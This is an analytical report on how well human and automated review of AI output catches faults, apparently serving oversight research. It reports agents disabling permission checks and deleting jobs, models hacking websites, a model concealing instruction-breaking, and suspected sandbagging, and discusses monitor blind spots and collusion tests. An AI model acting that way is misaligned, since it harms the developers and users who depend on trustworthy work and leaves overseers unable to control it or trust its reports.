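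$$0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.216,$$

so human review stops about 22% of harmful outputs. A new rule that every output must reach a person would raise this only to 27%. Perfect recognition would raise it to 43%. To stop 90% of harmful outputs with four equal shares, each share would have to be above 97%.

A developer can reply that it has several layers of checks. If one layer stops 22%, adding a second, identical layer raises that to 39% if the two fail independently, to 30% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and not at all if they fail on exactly the same cases. Even if every layer failed independently, it would take ten of them to stop 90%.

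### Does the output reach a person?

Anthropic's rule on code review is good evidence that people check AI output, at least for important code. But agents also run commands, start experiments and delete files, and people see most of these actions only if an automated monitor selects them.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report, one monitor examined 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. If the monitor samples actions independently, it will almost always examine at least one action from a 20-action session at the higher rate, but only 4% of the time at the lower one. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating from "very low" to "low" all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

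In another incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which alerted staff to the incident. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

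A check can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled safety filters for about 50,000 outside contractors for eleven months. The setting also disabled the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, according to ai.rud.is. The filters were meant to catch misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by the model, but human reviewers need logs to catch either.

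In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi uses another case to question Anthropic's confidence that it would notice widespread misalignment. thezvi writes that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of a test and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old runs.

Incidents like these show that harmful output sometimes reaches nobody, but not how often, because Anthropic can publish only the failures it has found.

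### Does she examine it and recognise the fault?

In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people still reviewed most changes but wrote far fewer comments per line. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". His remark doesn't establish how others at OpenAI work, but he is the kind of expert whose attention human-in-the-loop safety arguments depend on.

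Anthropic reasonably argues in its April update that its staff have an incentive to review Mythos Preview's work because they know the mistakes it often makes, such as writing vulnerable code or overstating research results. But this incentive weakens as the model becomes more reliable. In the simple calculation earlier in this report, a worker reduced checking enough to offset the whole improvement in the model. Anthropic counts limited trust in the model's reliability as a moderate safeguard against deliberately poor work, but that safeguard could weaken as the model improves, even if no rule changes.

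Whether a reviewer recognises a fault depends heavily on the kind of fault. People in the earlier experiments caught most typing errors but only about a third of an AI's wrong answers, so the invented 50% is not especially pessimistic. The figure could also fall over time. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were worse than those who didn't at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, which are the skills a reviewer needs.

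### Can she stop it in time?

A code reviewer can stop a bad change because she sees it before anyone merges it. Most of Anthropic's automated monitoring works after the fact, which is fine when the company can undo the damage. Anthropic calls this kind of monitoring "an unsuitable mitigation" for damage it can't undo. The company also has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models or lead to effective fixes.

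Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. A researcher who reads on Friday about jobs deleted on Monday is in that position. Anthropic has since added automatic controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping their permission checks, and these controls take no reviewer's time.

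### Will this still hold with more output?

In the invented example, a company's models produce 100 harmful outputs a year and human review stops 22. If the volume of output doubles while the fault rate and reviewer hours stay the same, the share that reviewers properly examine falls from 60% to 30%. Reviewers are as careful as before and still stop 22 harmful outputs, but the number that get through rises from 78 to 178.

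In the theoretical model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, any fixed amount of human oversight has a limit beyond which AI systems drift away from what people want, unless institutions add more capacity to steer them. The model doesn't show where that limit is for a real company, but if one exists, a safety argument based on today's reviewers is valid only up to some volume of work.

The volume of AI output to check is growing. In February, Anthropic wrote that Claude did no critical part of research and development without frequent human participation and review, and that it expected this to change. By August, according to figures Bodkin and colleagues cite, Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The February statement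 may still be true, but a person can approve a result in ten seconds, and the definition doesn't require her to understand it.

### Do separate checks fail separately?

Some apparent layers of checking are stages of a single check. Anthropic's AI supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week in February. Another model filtered out common false alarms, a summarising tool condensed the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full records. The researcher can dismiss false alarms but can't find anything the supervisor missed. Correct flags can also get lost between stages. The April monitors flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs, but the next stage passed neither on to a person.

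Human and AI review of the same code change are closer to being separate layers. But a person who reads the AI's comments first may mainly check the code those comments cover, and AI reviewers may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code. Anthropic tested for one form of this problem by giving Claude monitors the chance to overlook misbehaviour by another copy of the same model, and saw nothing concerning. It notes that the tests were small, probably not very realistic, and mostly graded by Claude. Because the tests were for deliberate collusion, they also wouldn't show when two models miss the same fault unintentionally.

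### Why harmful behaviour may be harder to catch than mistakes

The experiments in earlier sections mostly used ordinary errors, which are fairly common and not deliberately hidden. Misaligned behaviour can be much rarer. In its April update, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview sometimes broke instructions to get round an obstacle, and that in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single responses) it was also dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice. Even at that rate, someone reading completions at random would need to read about 1.5 million for a 95% chance of seeing one such case, assuming she recognised it immediately. At a minute each, that would take 25,000 hours. Anthropic found these cases with automated monitors, which is a strong argument for having them.

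Deliberately poor work, often called sandbagging, is even harder to catch because it may contain no specific fault that a reviewer can identify. If a model writes working code that is slower than necessary, or pursues a research idea it has reason to think is weak, each piece of work can pass review. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is "very worried" that the company's GPT-6 Astra model does this on safety-related tasks it dislikes. This is one employee's concern rather than a measurement, but OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

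In February, Anthropic rated its monitoring as only a weak safeguard against sandbagging on safety research. It relied more on evidence that Claude was unlikely to sandbag, and estimated that selective sandbagging would at most roughly quadruple the time an experiment took. Its argument about this risk therefore depended little on human review. A developer might learn more by giving a model two large sets of matched tasks, with only one set presented as safety research, because a gap between the results could reveal sandbagging that no single output would show.

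### What a sample can show

The arithmetic above understates the value of human review when the purpose of the review is to learn how often a model produces faulty output. A company can discover that it has a problem without catching every fault, and can then retrain or withdraw the model. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight of individual outputs.

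If a share $f$ of outputs is faulty and reviewers recognise a share $d$ of the faults they see, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ random checks is

$$1-(1-fd)^n.$$

If 1% of outputs are faulty, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault when reviewers recognise every fault, and a 78% chance when they recognise half. Reviewers who recognise half would need about 600 checks to reach 95%, which many organisations can afford. But a company can infer little from a clean sample until it has measured $d$, the share of faults its reviewers recognise. If 300 checks find no faults, the company can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 1% if its reviewers recognise every fault, but only that it is below 10% if they recognise a tenth.

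These calculations only work if the sample is random. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 records a week, so they would reach 300 in six weeks, but AI monitors select those records because they look worrying. This is a sensible way to find bad behaviour, but it gives a poor estimate of how common that behaviour is. Adding a few randomly chosen records each week would help improve the estimate.

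Sampling does nothing to stop a single irreversible act, and Anthropic's April argument depends partly on the expectation that a model that attempts sabotage once will do so several times, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. To support this, Anthropic calculates that a model deciding independently at each of many opportunities will more likely than not make either no attempt or at least two. The calculation is correct but doesn't support the expectation. At the rate that makes exactly one attempt most likely, the chances are 37% for none, 37% for one and 26% for two or more. At that rate, a model that makes any attempt makes only one 58% of the time, and this percentage is higher if attempts are rarer. A good monitor might still catch that one attempt, though possibly too late.

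### Saving review for what matters most

Irreversible actions need a check beforehand, and a company has time for this if it reserves human review for them. In another invented example, agents take 10,000 actions a day and reviewers have 50 hours a day between them. If they divide their time evenly, each action gets 18 seconds. If only 100 actions could do serious damage, reviewers can spend half an hour on each of those and let the rest through. Anthropic already does something like this for its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A second employee has to approve any request for access.

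Reserving human review for dangerous actions is probably the best defence of keeping a human in the loop, because the checking budget can then cover the work. It depends on knowing in advance which actions are dangerous. If the sorting system misses a tenth of them, even perfect reviewers can stop at most 90%. Access to model weights is easy to recognise as dangerous, but code changes are harder to sort. For example, a one-line change at Anthropic looked routine but would have broken a login system.

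### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test of human oversight, the comprehension audit. Outside experts work inside an AI developer for several months and choose a piece of its research or engineering, such as a change to how it trains a model, which may include hundreds of commits (saved changes to the code) and many pull requests. The auditors study the code, experiments and records before they tell the team about the audit. Then they call the people responsible to a meeting of about 90 minutes, at short enough notice that nobody can learn the work from scratch.

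The team may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. At least one person must show a thorough understanding of the design, the behaviour of the code and the process behind it. Good familiarity is enough for the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does beyond what experts in the field generally understand.

The audit results in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, a whole unit can be suspended from releasing anything. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to read more carefully if they might be audited. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

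A sample of audits can reveal a general loss of understanding. If a tenth of a company's work would fail, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. At a 5% failure rate, the same chance requires 45 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the chance with 22 audits at the 10% failure rate falls to 68%.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or roughly 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours from the company's staff. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, a small expense for a company that spends billions on AI. The estimate excludes training the auditors and setting up their access. It also excludes the time staff need to understand their work well enough to pass, which probably takes more hours than anything else. If 200 engineers each need three more hours a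 week, that adds 7,800 hours over the three months. If the company introduces audits without lowering its output targets, staff have to absorb those hours.

The proposal faces other objections. Auditors may depend on the developer for income or access, which is why Bodkin and colleagues favour mandatory audits in which the company can't choose its auditor. Competition might push companies to weaken the standard. Staff could be blamed for systems that nobody could understand, so the proposal makes understanding a team's collective responsibility and doesn't let it affect performance reviews.

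Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if a pilot found no gaps, this could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit can't detect when they don't. To help separate the two, the company could send some teams to answer questions about work that was not theirs, without telling the auditors. If those teams pass, the audit isn't measuring understanding.

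Reviewers can also understand a piece of work without finding its faults. A team might explain a design perfectly and still miss a hidden flaw in the code. An audit can show that reviewers are equipped to recognise faults, but measuring how many they catch requires planting faults in the work.

Some researchers would rather let AI systems do the reviewing and give up on human comprehension. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate for this. That is a fair reply, but human review without a measured detection rate hasn't been shown to be adequate either.

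### What a developer should disclose

Each condition in the argument corresponds to something a developer could measure and publish:

| What the argument assumes | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The output reaches a person | The share of outputs that people see before use, at each level of risk, and a list of uses that no monitor covers |
| She examines it | The number of reviewers, the hours set aside for them, the hours they spend, and the volume of output over the same period |
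| She recognises the fault | The share of planted faults that reviewers catch, including rare ones, and their rate of false alarms |
| She can stop it | The share of irreversible actions that wait for approval, and the usual time from a warning to a response |
| Separate checks fail separately | The share of faults missed by one check that the next one catches |
| All of this lasts | The volume of output at which the company will add reviewers or slow down |

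If reviewers have prepared for the kinds of fault planted in a test, catching them is weak evidence that they will catch other kinds. thezvi makes a similar objection to Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe, calling it weak evidence of general safety because the company designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the planted faults, and reviewers should not have practised on the same kinds.

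Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some of this private. Anthropic withholds details of its monitoring weaknesses so they don't end up in search results or the training data of future models. Developers could give a list of unmonitored uses to independent auditors instead of publishing it. Reviewers' hours are much less sensitive, since knowing how many people review code doesn't help a model get past them.

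Those hours would also be the easiest figure to publish and one of the most informative. If a company reported that 40 reviewers had 20 hours each to check 16,000 changes a week, anyone could calculate that they had three minutes per change. The company might have a good explanation, such as automatic tests that cover thousands of trivial edits, and could include it in its safety argument.
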